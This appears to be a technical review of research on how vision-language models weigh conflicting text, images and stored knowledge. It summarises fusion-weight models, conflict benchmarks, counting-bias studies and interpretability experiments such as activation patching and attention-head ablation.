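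### A rule for combining the evidence

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) proposes a single rule that could explain why models follow the text in some settings and the image in others. The idea comes from research on human perception. Psychologists first explained conflicts between the senses as one sense dominating the other, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. Later experiments showed that which sense dominates can change when one becomes less reliable.

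Suppose that the text t supports the answer a_T, the image v supports a different answer a_V, and q is the question. The model's preference is the log-odds

s_J = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q)].

A positive value favours the text's answer. Bayes' rule separates this into two terms:

s_J = log [P(t, v | a_T, q) / P(t, v | a_V, q)] + log [P(a_T | q) / P(a_V | q)].

The first term compares how probable the two inputs would be if each answer were true. The second, π_0, is the language prior, which is the model's preference from the question alone, expressed as log-odds.

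The first assumption is that the model treats text and image as independent evidence once the answer is given. If the banana is green, for instance, the wording of the caption provides no further clue to what the photograph looks like. The joint probability of text and image is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

s_J = e_T + e_V + π_0.

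Here e_T = log [P(t | a_T, q) / P(t | a_V, q)] is the evidence from the text, and e_V is the same quantity for the image. In a typical conflict, e_T is positive and e_V is negative.

Researchers can't measure e_T and e_V directly because a VLM gives probabilities for answers, not for passages or photographs, but they can calculate both by giving the model one input at a time. If s_T is the log-odds with only the text and the question, Bayes' rule gives s_T = e_T + π_0, so e_T = s_T − π_0. Likewise, e_V = s_V − π_0, where s_V is the log-odds with only the image and the question. The evidence from an input is therefore how far it shifts the log-odds from their value with neither the text nor the image.

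The second assumption is that a model may count an input for more or less in combination than it does alone, by a factor that stays the same across examples:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0.

β_T and β_V are fusion weights that the researchers fit to the model's outputs, unlike the weights that training builds into a network. If β_T/β_V is above one, the model gives more weight to textual evidence than to visual evidence of the same strength.

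### Predicting the effect of damage

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, using 2,765 conflicts. They took 1,000 each from VQA v2 and DocVQA, using the corrupted passages that Deng and colleagues had written, and made the other 765 from RealworldQA.

Each conflict had 36 versions, one for each combination of six levels of text noise and six levels of blur. The noise replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in the passage with random words. The researchers fitted the two weights separately for each model and dataset, using only the 11 versions in which at most one input was damaged. They then predicted the model's preference in the other 25 versions, where both inputs were damaged, for conflicts not used in the fitting.

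The table compares the rule with four alternatives. R² is the share of the variation in log-odds that a rule predicts, averaged here over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident input | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence with equal weights of one | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Weighted evidence | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
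| Weighted evidence plus an interaction | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Weighted evidence with a free prior weight and constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

The first rule did not do best, which suggests that models don't simply use the more confident input and ignore the other. Adding the interaction term, which lets the effect of the text depend on what the image shows, brought almost no improvement. This supports the independence assumption, which is surprising because attention can mix text and image at any layer. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can fit curves and many kinds of interactions, raised R² by at most 0.015.

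The weights also worked for other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image, and had a language model rewrite each passage to give progressively weaker support for its answer. For example, a passage about a skier first named the brand Rossignol, then mentioned a French manufacturer, and finally contained nothing about the brand. Weights from the original grid gave an R² of 0.68 to 0.85 on the new grid, within about 0.02 of the R² from weights fitted to the new damage.

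The rule takes the model's measured preferences with the damaged text alone and with the damaged image alone, and predicts how they combine. It doesn't predict how damage affects each input.

### How text can prevail with the smaller weight

GLM-4.6V-Flash on VQA v2 shows why it helps to separate weight from evidence. The figures below are averages for undamaged inputs.

| Source | Evidence | Weight | Contribution |
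|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +8.34 | 0.479 | +4.00 |
| Image | −2.95 | 0.773 | −2.28 |
| Prior | −0.24 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Total | | | +1.48 |

The text gets 0.62 times the weight of the image but supplies 2.83 times the evidence, so it contributes 1.75 times as much to the decision. The model therefore follows the text despite its lower weight. If noise halved the evidence from the text, the text's contribution would fall to 2.00 and the total to −0.52, and the model would follow the image even though the weights hadn't changed.

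On VQA v2, text comes out ahead in all four models, for different reasons.

| Model | Text weight / image weight | Text evidence / image evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.45 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.04 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.62 | 2.83 | 1.75 |

The product is above one in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Qwen3.5-4B on documents, where it is 0.95, compared with 1.94 for the same model on RealworldQA. The model gives vision more weight than text on both datasets, but the text's advantage in evidence is twice as large on RealworldQA as on documents.

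Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger textual evidence. This is convincing for GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5, because both give vision more weight than text on every dataset, however the researchers fit the weights. But Deng and colleagues tested none of the four models in Barua's study. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which followed the text more than any other model in Deng's study, might still give text a much larger weight.

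"Evidence" here also means what a model gets from an input, not what the input contains. A model with poor vision extracts little from even a clear photograph, so under the rule, its reliance on text counts as a result of weak visual evidence instead of bias. Given only the image, GLM-4.6V preferred the image's answer in 74% of the VQA v2 conflicts and the text's answer in the rest. The researchers also shrank the images to about 276,000 pixels, roughly a fifteenth of the average document scan, which probably removed some visual evidence before they added any blur.

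The same calculation could explain the reversal between arithmetic and charts. With fixed weights, damaging the text shifts the log-odds by β_T times the textual evidence lost, and damaging the image shifts them by β_V times the visual evidence lost. Either shift can be larger, depending on how much evidence each kind of damage destroys. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for lost accuracy, but a model can lose a lot of evidence without changing its answer. Measuring a model's preferences on their conflict examples, with the text alone and with the image alone, would test this explanation.

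It also fits the distraction results. An irrelevant caption provides little evidence for any answer, so it should change the model's choice mainly when the image supports the right answer only slightly more than the others, which is what Zhou and colleagues found.

### Where the rule falls short

The rule predicts some of a model's outputs from others, so a good fit doesn't show that any part of the network computes e_T or multiplies it by β_T. The weights may also depend on the prompt. Barua and colleagues always placed the image before the text, and at least in Phi-3.5, the order affects which one the model follows.

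The log-odds show which of two candidate answers a model favours, but in free generation it might write neither. As a check, the researchers presented the two answers as options and let the models reason before choosing. They kept the 75–80% of cases in which a model chose the same answer after they swapped the option letters. The models' choices matched the log-odds in 75–82% of these cases, but in only 63–69% of the third of these cases with the weakest preferences.

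The fit is worse for Gemma 3 than for the other models, with an average R² of 0.69 and only 0.61 on RealworldQA. Gemma 3 was also unusually sensitive to the form of an answer. In one check it wrote "No" while giving almost no probability to "no", so the researchers had to begin its answers with a fixed phrase. The fit is better for the larger Gemma 3 12B, at 0.76. This version gives vision more weight on all three datasets, while the smaller version's weights are closer to equal or favour text.

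The prior is the least tested part of the rule. In Qwen3.5-4B, it had only 53–66% of the weight that Bayes' rule implies, and the researchers didn't vary prior beliefs separately from the evidence. Stored knowledge also may not behave like a fixed term in a sum. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found that models tend to favour information in the prompt about entities named in text, but stored knowledge about entities shown in images.

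### Compromise or copying?

Most of these conflicts force a choice between two answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a numerical question, which allows a compromise. The image shows a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, and a sentence gives the marker's position either exactly or as a range. In the conflict trials, the image and the sentence disagree by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers varied the marker's blurriness and the range's width over six levels each, and calculated how much weight each of six VLMs gave the image.

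An ideal observer would weight each source by its reliability. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ideal weight for the image is

σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_v²),

where σ_t² and σ_v² are the mean squared errors the model makes from the text alone and from the image alone. If the text gives errors twice as large as the image does, the image should get a weight of 4/5.

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable relative to the text, but they adjusted too little. Xie and Alanwar compared the models with a version of the ideal that assumes every position in the stated range is equally likely. The weights changed by 82% of the ideal amount in Qwen3-VL-32B and by only 11% in Phi-4-multimodal. The models' average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

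Depending on the model, 39–78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the text. Some of these were correct, because one of the six text levels gave an exact position. But an average weight can hide how often a model copies the text. Suppose the image puts the marker at 0.60 and the text puts it at 0.50. A model that always answers 0.53 gives the image a weight of 0.3. A model that answers 0.50 seven times out of ten and 0.60 the other three times has the same average weight, even though each of its answers matches only one source.

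This is consistent with the finding that models blend evidence, because that finding concerns probabilities. Xie and Alanwar used greedy decoding, so a gradual change in probabilities can appear in the written answers as a sudden switch from one source to the other.

Related systems can neglect the text instead. Xie and Alanwar also tested robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They replaced the instruction with one for another task in the same scene. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had identified the task during training, it carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time and usually performed the original task. Another policy, π0.5, carried out the new instruction 28% of the time in those scenes.

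This suggests that a model can learn to ignore an instruction if the image makes it redundant during training, but a direct test didn't confirm it. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA on images with a coloured square that identified the task. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy still followed the instruction 92% of the time and hardly used the square.

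## When the image contradicts what the model expects, which wins?

An image can also conflict with a model's stored knowledge, even when the prompt contains no misleading text. A VLM shown a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder may still answer "parrot" because it associates pirates with parrots. Researchers call it prior override when a model gives the answer its language prior favours even though the image shows something else. In some tests, models follow the image in about four conflicts out of five, while in others they almost never report that a dog has five legs. Much of that difference comes from the choice of pictures.

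### Making the pictures

WHOOPS is a collection of 500 implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a completion test called WHOOPS-AHA!. For each image, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the", and two lists of endings. One list fits common knowledge ("moon", "night") and the other fits the picture ("sun", "daylight"). ViLP, another test, pairs each of 300 questions with two generated images, each of which gives the question an unusual answer.

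Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual CounterFact dataset in *Pixels Versus Priors* by changing either the colour or the size of everyday objects. For colour, they asked a VLM which colours an object was likely to have, then recoloured a photograph of it in one of the least likely, to produce images such as a blue strawberry. For size, they chose pairs of objects whose sizes differ at least tenfold and reversed their relative sizes, so that a fly is bigger than a strawberry.

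The wording of the question also mattered. On questions like "What color is this strawberry?", three models with about 7 billion parameters followed the altered images with 82–94% accuracy across colour and size. On colour, LLaVA-NeXT did almost as well with altered pictures as with normal ones. But when the question was "What color are most strawberries?", LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 84% with normal pictures to 38% with altered ones. The image overrode the general knowledge needed to answer, so following the image isn't always right.

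### Four stripes and five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made smaller changes. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth to mammals, and altered flags, chess sets and game boards. Then they asked models to count. They also tested models on optical illusions, half of them modified to reverse the usual answer, and on grids in which one cell breaks the pattern.

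Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini averaged 17.1% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected answer rather than the image. The table compares them with GPT-5, the best of the newer models in the paper, and with Molmo-7B-D, a small open model whose training included pointing at objects.

| Task | Five-model average | GPT-5 | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 4.8% | 45.8% |
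| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% | 59.6% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% | 24.3% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% | 60.7% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Average | 17.1% | 30.7% | 38.4% |

The illusion questions raise the averages because they are yes-or-no, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Without them, the five models average 11.4%. Grok-4, the other newer model, scored 17.7% overall.

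Vo and colleagues attribute the errors to stored knowledge. As a check, they gave the five models unaltered images, and every model answered every question correctly. But a model can answer those questions from memory, so the check doesn't show that it can count. In the animal task, every altered animal has one extra leg, so a model that misses a leg gives the same answer as one that relies on stored knowledge.

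Other experiments separate the two explanations better. Removing the background, or much of the rest of the object, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers to 35%. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Both results suggest that recognizing the subject triggers the expected answer, although counting may also be easier in a picture with less in it.

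Weak counting also causes errors, at least in some models. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of expected answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, so o4-mini was still miscounting. The same prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.5% to 60.8%, so that model could often count the legs correctly when told the number was unusual.

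The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder. It distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy, while the full model answered "4" almost every time. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. However, the full model was also only 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, while the classifier reached 99%. The model has no stored fact about the number of rectangles that could contradict the image, so it evidently leaves some visual information unused even without a conflict.

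### How often the image wins

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models, covering eight architectures, on 2,320 conflicts between an image and the model's prior expectations: 500 from WHOOPS-AHA!, 600 from ViLP and 1,220 from Visual CounterFact. The study measured whether each model gave a higher probability to the answer supported by the image or the one supported by the prior. On WHOOPS-AHA!, the image-supported answer was more probable in 64% (Emu3) to 82% (Idefics2) of conflicts. Replacing the image with a blank grey one eliminated 90–99% of these preferences for the image-supported answer, so they did depend on the image.

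Ortu and colleagues found nearly the same split on WHOOPS. The knowledge-based answer prevailed in only 27% of conflicts for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3 12B. But they treat following the image as the behaviour to explain, and call the image's answer "counterfactual", while Vankadaru and DuTell treat cases where the prior prevails as failures. The two papers' titles suggest opposite results, that seeing overrides knowing and that belief comes first, but both papers describe models that follow the image about three times out of four.

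The image can also win by a small margin. Without the picture of the wolf, LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78%. When the picture is included, "sun" becomes more likely than "moon", but only by 26% to 17%.

How often the image wins depends on which conflicts the researchers count. Vankadaru and DuTell test a model only on items where it prefers the expected answer without the image, which leaves 391 to 425 of the 500 WHOOPS items, depending on the model. This filter ensures a real conflict, but it also excludes items where the image has little or no prior to overcome, which probably lowers the image's win rate.

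A second selection raises the image's win rate. Some of the experiments need an outline of the contradicting object, which a segmentation model can supply for 85–87% of the WHOOPS conflicts. On those conflicts, the image wins four to six percentage points more often than on the full set. For LLaVA-1.5, the image won 78% of the 361 conflicts with an outline, and the overall figures imply that it won only about 44% of the other 55. Objects that the segmentation model can't find are probably also hard for a vision-language model to recognize.

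The same reasoning helps explain the gap between WHOOPS and the counting tests. The contradicting object in a WHOOPS image typically covers about a tenth of the picture, and the model only has to name it. A fifth leg or a fourth stripe is smaller, and the model has to count exactly. The scoring also differs, since Vankadaru and DuTell compare only two candidate answers, while a model in the counting test can give many different wrong answers. Neither figure is a general rate at which VLMs follow the image when it contradicts what they expect.

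### Clarity and expectation

To see what tips the decision, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise in steps. They measured the strength of each prior as the log-odds of the expected answer without an image. Then they fitted

log-odds that the image wins = a · log τ − b · π + c.

Here τ is the image's clarity. For blur, τ = 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The term π is the strength of the prior compared with the average item, and c is a constant. The formula also has a small adjustment for noise. The weights a and b come from fitting the formula to the model's decisions.

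For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. With these values, the formula predicts that a blur of 8 pixels would lower the image's chance of winning from 50% to about 22%. Making the odds of the expected answer 20 times higher, without the blur, would lower it from 50% to about 34%.

Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In the other, Gemma 3, the weight on the prior could have been zero. Letting the effect of blur depend on the strength of the prior barely improved the fit, so the two effects roughly add in log-odds. Changing the prior directly by adding a phrase before the statement also moved the decisions of three LLaVA models in the predicted direction.

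Together, clarity and prior strength explain only 3–10% of the variation in which answer wins, whereas the weighted-evidence rule for conflicts between text and image predicted most of the variation in log-odds. That rule used the evidence a model drew from each image. By contrast, τ has the same value for every image with the same blur, even if one eagle is unmistakable and another looks rather like a parrot. Log-odds are also easier to predict than a win or loss.

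Three of the models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. In these models, the weight on clarity was close to zero when the researchers blurred the full-size images, but rose to 0.31–0.33 when they blurred the images after shrinking them. Researchers who blur only the full-size images could wrongly conclude that image quality doesn't affect a model's output.

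A model can sensibly rely more on its prior when the image is poor. Suppose pirates carry parrots 19 times as often as eagles, and a blurry shape fits an eagle four times as well as a parrot. The odds still favour a parrot by 19 to 4, so "parrot" would be right about 83% of the time. If a sharp photograph fits an eagle 1,000 times as well as a parrot, "eagle" would be right about 98% of the time.

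Conflict tests can't show the value of such guesses because the unusual answer is always correct. Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models weigh the image and the prior optimally. Still, the models followed the prior in 18–36% of the WHOOPS conflicts even when the images were undamaged, which is harder to defend.

### The eagle and the rest of the picture

If a model uses the image, its answer should depend more on the object that contradicts its expectation (the eagle) than on the background (the ship). Vankadaru and DuTell tested this by editing the object, the rest of the picture, or a region of the same size elsewhere. Blurring only the object lowered the log-odds of the answer that matched the image by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. In ten of the eleven models, blurring the object, adding noise to it or removing its colour weakened that answer more than making the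 same edit to the rest of the picture. In Gemma 3, this held for blur and noise but not for colour. Removing colour from an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect.

They also ran the test in reverse, blurring the whole image heavily and then restoring one part. For five of the nine models tested, the table shows how often the answer matched the image and how many percentage points each restoration added.

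| Model | Image wins, all blurred | Image wins, undamaged | Object restored | Equal area elsewhere restored | All but the object restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38% | 78% | +35.2 | +5.5 | +23.8 |
| Emu3 | 33% | 70% | +24.4 | +1.1 | +21.8 |
| Fuyu-8B | 49% | 73% | +21.9 | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 84% | +14.8 | −0.3 | +9.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% | 86% | +12.1 | −1.7 | +4.4 |

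The object is the most useful part of the image for its size, but the surroundings also help. In Emu3, restoring everything except the object recovered nearly as much as restoring the object. This may be because a sharp scene makes a blurred object easier to identify, though the surroundings also cover about nine times the object's area.

Sharpening the object in an undamaged image or raising the object's contrast did not reliably increase the image's win rate in any of nine models, although the researchers had predicted it would. Cropping the image to the object lowered the win rate in eight of the models, by 2 to 13 points. Cropping switched some answers from matching the prior to matching the image, but it switched more in the opposite direction.

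Three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, behaved similarly in the tests the researchers could run on them. All three favoured the image more when it was clearer. They kept the answer that matched the image 83–91% of the time when a crop showed the object, and 30–51% of the time when a crop of the same size came from a random place. The experiments on model internals cover only open models, because they can't be run through an interface.

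The object mattered less in ordinary photographs. On NaturalBench, which pairs each yes-or-no question with two photographs that have different answers, three LLaVA models were 22–37 points less accurate when the image contradicted the answer they gave without it. Removing colour from the object shifted the log-odds about as much as removing it from the rest of the image. But the prior in this test was mostly a bias towards answering "yes" or "no", which has little to do with any particular object.

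### Twenty attention heads

Each attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Vankadaru and DuTell looked for the point at which evidence from the object reaches the place where the model produces its answer, and for the heads that deliver it.

The researchers ran each model on an original image and on a greyscale copy, which weakens the evidence. They then copied hidden states from the greyscale run into the original run, an eighth of the layers at a time. If this lowered the log-odds as much as the greyscale image did, the evidence was passing through that point. In early layers, only changes at the image positions had this effect, while in late layers, changes at the answer position mattered most. The two effects became equal at a point 53% to 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. This shift has to happen somewhere because the answer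 is computed from the last position, but it could have happened much earlier or later.

The researchers then used half the conflicts to choose the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer, and tested those heads on the other half. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reversed 2% of the image's wins in Gemma 3 and 4–25% in the other models. Replacing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. The chosen heads therefore contribute to the decision, but at least three-quarters of the image's wins remained after their outputs were replaced.

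Across nine models, amplifying the heads threefold corrected 12–33% of the conflicts in which the model had followed its prior instead of the image. But it did not work as a general correction. On ViLP, amplifying the heads chosen from WHOOPS did better than amplifying random ones in only five of the nine models, and it also turned too many correct answers into wrong ones.

Ortu and colleagues produced larger shifts by adjusting two groups of 20 heads at once. In LLaVA-NeXT, they reduced the attention that image-favouring heads paid to the image and increased the attention that knowledge-favouring heads paid to the text. This raised the share of knowledge-based answers from 27% to 74%, while the opposite adjustment lowered it from 27% to 16%. The first adjustment converted about two-thirds of the image-based answers, and the second converted about two-fifths of the knowledge-based ones. In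 both studies, reducing the image's influence was easier than increasing it.

Researchers disagree about what the image-favouring heads normally do. Ortu and colleagues found that suppressing these heads' attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged, and concluded that models use them specifically when the image and the prior conflict. Vankadaru and DuTell found that removing the heads lowered the log-odds of the image's answer even when the prior agreed with it, so they describe the heads as part of how models ordinarily process images.

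The second conclusion has better support. Answers on POPE are "yes" or "no", but the researchers chose these heads because they promote words such as "sun", so the heads might do little on POPE and still help the model name objects elsewhere. Accuracy can also stay the same while the log-odds fall. However, in LLaVA-NeXT, removing the heads lowered the log-odds more when image and prior conflicted (by 1.30) than when they agreed (by 0.66).

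### Passing the checks and still answering wrongly

A model might recognize the contradicting evidence and answer from its prior anyway. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked for such cases in captions with a missing word. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a model may fill in "volleyball".

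Before comparing each model's completion, the researchers asked it three kinds of question, such as whether soccer was being played, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer. In cases where a model kept a wrong answer it had also given without the image, four models passed the first check 64–93% of the time, the second 74–89%, and the third only 16–30%.

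This pattern could mean that the model perceives the image well but fails to rule out the tempting alternative. However, a model that tends to say "yes" would produce the same pattern without looking closely at the picture, because the correct answer is always "yes" for the first two checks and always "no" for the third.

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which a model passed all three checks. In those cases, five models completed the caption correctly 90 to 98% of the time. The prior sometimes overrode the image even when the model had apparently perceived it correctly, but this was uncommon here. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the prior was very strong, though the weaker-prior groups used for comparison were small, with only 43 to 69 cases in four of the five models.

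Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what the captions described. For example, replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her" could change the missing word a model supplied. They selected 500 such pairs of captions to show that this can happen, so the pairs don't measure how often it does.

### Showing the model examples

A better prompt might be enough to correct a model that can read the image but defaults to its prior, although general instructions do little. When Vo and colleagues told models to answer only from what was visible, average accuracy rose by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7 points.

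Worked examples can help much more. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, placed up to 32 images with questions and correct answers in the prompt. They tested counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations, using 650 images that matched the usual expectation and 510 that contradicted it. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on the contradicting images and 2.9 on the others. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the contradicting images and lost 1.6 on the others. This suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have improved results on both kinds of image.

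Models with roughly 30 billion parameters from five families all improved over the whole set, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter version got worse at judging direction in the contradicting images.

Wang and colleagues argue that the examples shift the model's attention away from cues that suggest the expected answer and towards the relevant evidence. To test part of this, they blocked visual tokens that represented the familiar subject, such as the peacock rather than its legs. With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other tokens helped less on all five tasks. These results fit the earlier finding that models count better when less of the familiar subject is visible.

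The examples may also weaken the prior in a simpler way. Where possible, half of them showed altered objects, so unusual answers were common in the prompt. This could make the model less likely to give the expected answer even if it used the image no more than before. The counting results are consistent with this explanation. With 16 examples, the two largest models gained about 30 points on animals with an unusual number of legs but lost 6 to 7 points on normal ones.

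Examples did not fix the model's weak counting. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. On plain shapes, where the model has no stored fact to answer from, they did not consistently help with counts from 8 to 16 and sometimes made the model less accurate.

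## Where inside the network does image information gain or lose its influence?

When a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, the encoder or connector may have lost the colour before it reached the language model, or the language model may have received the colour and answered "yellow" anyway. Both faults produce the same answer, so researchers examine the hidden states to tell them apart.

### Three ways to look inside

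A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a hidden state. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses probes to predict a count from 1 to 9 at the last prompt token, where the model begins its answer. If a probe predicts "3" when the picture shows a three-legged ostrich, information about the extra leg has reached that position. But the model may not use that information, because its later layers may process the hidden state differently from the probe.

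To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying hidden states from one run into another. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran VLMs on images of a blue banana and a yellow one. They then repeated the blue run, replacing hidden states at one layer with states from the yellow run. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the model was relying on the states they replaced.

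Attention blocking instead stops some positions in the network from attending to others. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this across a band of nine layers while asking questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" If the probability of "wood" falls when the question tokens can't attend to the image, the model normally uses that connection. The size of the fall is only a rough guide to the connection's importance, because the model wasn't trained with connections blocked.

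### From the image to the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced how image information moves through four LLaVA models, using six types of question about everyday photographs. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, information passed from the image to the question tokens in two stages. Blocking that path in roughly the first five layers cut the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average, enough to take it from 0.90 to 0.36. Blocking it around layer 10 cut the probability by about 21% on four of the six question types, and by less on the other two.

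In the first transfer, the patches outside the objects in the question mattered most, so the question tokens seem to pick up a general impression of the scene. In the second, the patches showing those objects mattered most. The middle layers then pass the combined information from the question tokens to the last position. Blocking that step lowered the probability by up to about 30%, while blocking the last position from attending to the image directly had little effect.

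The study used only questions that the models answered correctly, so it doesn't show where image information is lost when a model answers incorrectly. Three of the six question types also list the possible answers, which gives the model a convenient place to store image information. For example, it could mark the word "wood" as the option that fits the door. The one type with a slight direct flow from image to answer was an open question about an object's attributes.

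Longer answers rely more on the direct path from image tokens to generated tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe pictures and scored the descriptions with F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 fell to 0 when they blocked the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, but was still about 0.4 when they blocked the generated tokens instead. The tokens of a prompt like "describe the image" had therefore stored a usable summary. Fine details came directly from the image tokens, and layers 20 to 40 carried most of the information.

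Patching suggests a different role for the question tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced states at a middle layer of each network, such as layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replacing only the image tokens' states changed 51–84% of answers from the altered colour to the usual one, depending on the model. Replacing only the text tokens' states changed 0–2%, and replacing only the last token's state changed 0–1%.

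If the question tokens already held the banana's colour by layer 12, replacing them should have had a larger effect. Perhaps a question like "What color is the banana?" offers no candidate answer to mark, so the model collects the colour directly from the image. Or the question tokens may keep drawing on the image after layer 12, which would restore the original colour after the swap. Either explanation fits the earlier finding that, when image and prior conflict, the evidence moves to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

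Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give more prominence to another result, that replacing the states at every position changed 60–84% of answers. This is little help in locating where the colour matters, because the replacement would have the same effect at any layer. Once every state at a layer comes from the yellow run, the later layers have no other input, so they must begin the answer as they would for the yellow banana.

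The depth of the first transfer may also vary between models. According to *FlowMM* (2025), tokens in the shallow layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend mostly to tokens of the same type, image or text, and attention between the two types increases deeper in the network. This seems to conflict with LLaVA's early transfer, but important information can still move through connections with low attention weights, and *FlowMM* did not block any connections in this comparison.

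### Does the model wait until the end?

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that VLMs process the text first and retrieve visual information only in the last few layers. They suggest this happens because the encoder has already processed the visual tokens, while word vectors start out with little meaning and need many layers of processing.

The main test used PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, and replaced the hidden states in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. Doing this to the image tokens barely changed the next-token probabilities, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the text tokens. Tests on Qwen2-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-10B showed the same contrast.

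The paper infers from the small divergence that visual states hardly change between early and late layers. However, the divergence would also be small if the last layers no longer used the image tokens, whatever those tokens contained. Pasting the early visual states into the middle layers had a larger effect (0.89), which suggests that the model draws much of its image information from the tokens there. Pasting in states from a different picture at layers 15–17 would show whether the last layers still use the image.

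The large effect for text is also less informative than it looks, because the text tokens include the last position, where the model computes its answer. Replacing the state at that position in a late layer with one from layer 2 destroys the answer, whatever role the image plays.

Shanbhag and colleagues also report that the average attention weight on visual tokens peaks at 0.0013 in layer 16. This can't be an average over all 1,024 visual tokens, because their weights would then add up to more than one. Switching off the heads with the most attention on the image had mixed results. With 20 heads off, the share of captions that a judge model accepted fell from 83% to 66%. The share of accepted answers to questions rose from 68% to 72% with five or ten heads off, but returned to 68% with 20 off. Late retrieval is possible in these small models, but the experiments don't establish it.

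### Blue bananas that models call yellow

The patching experiments show which states a model relies on, but not whether its wrong answers come from missing evidence. To test this, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared successes and failures on 493 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact, in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The first analysis used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer to show which word the model would rank highest if it stopped there. On average, the altered colour overtook the usual one 36–71% of the way through the network. By the final layer, it was ahead in 58% of cases for InternVL2-8B and 96% for both LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B.

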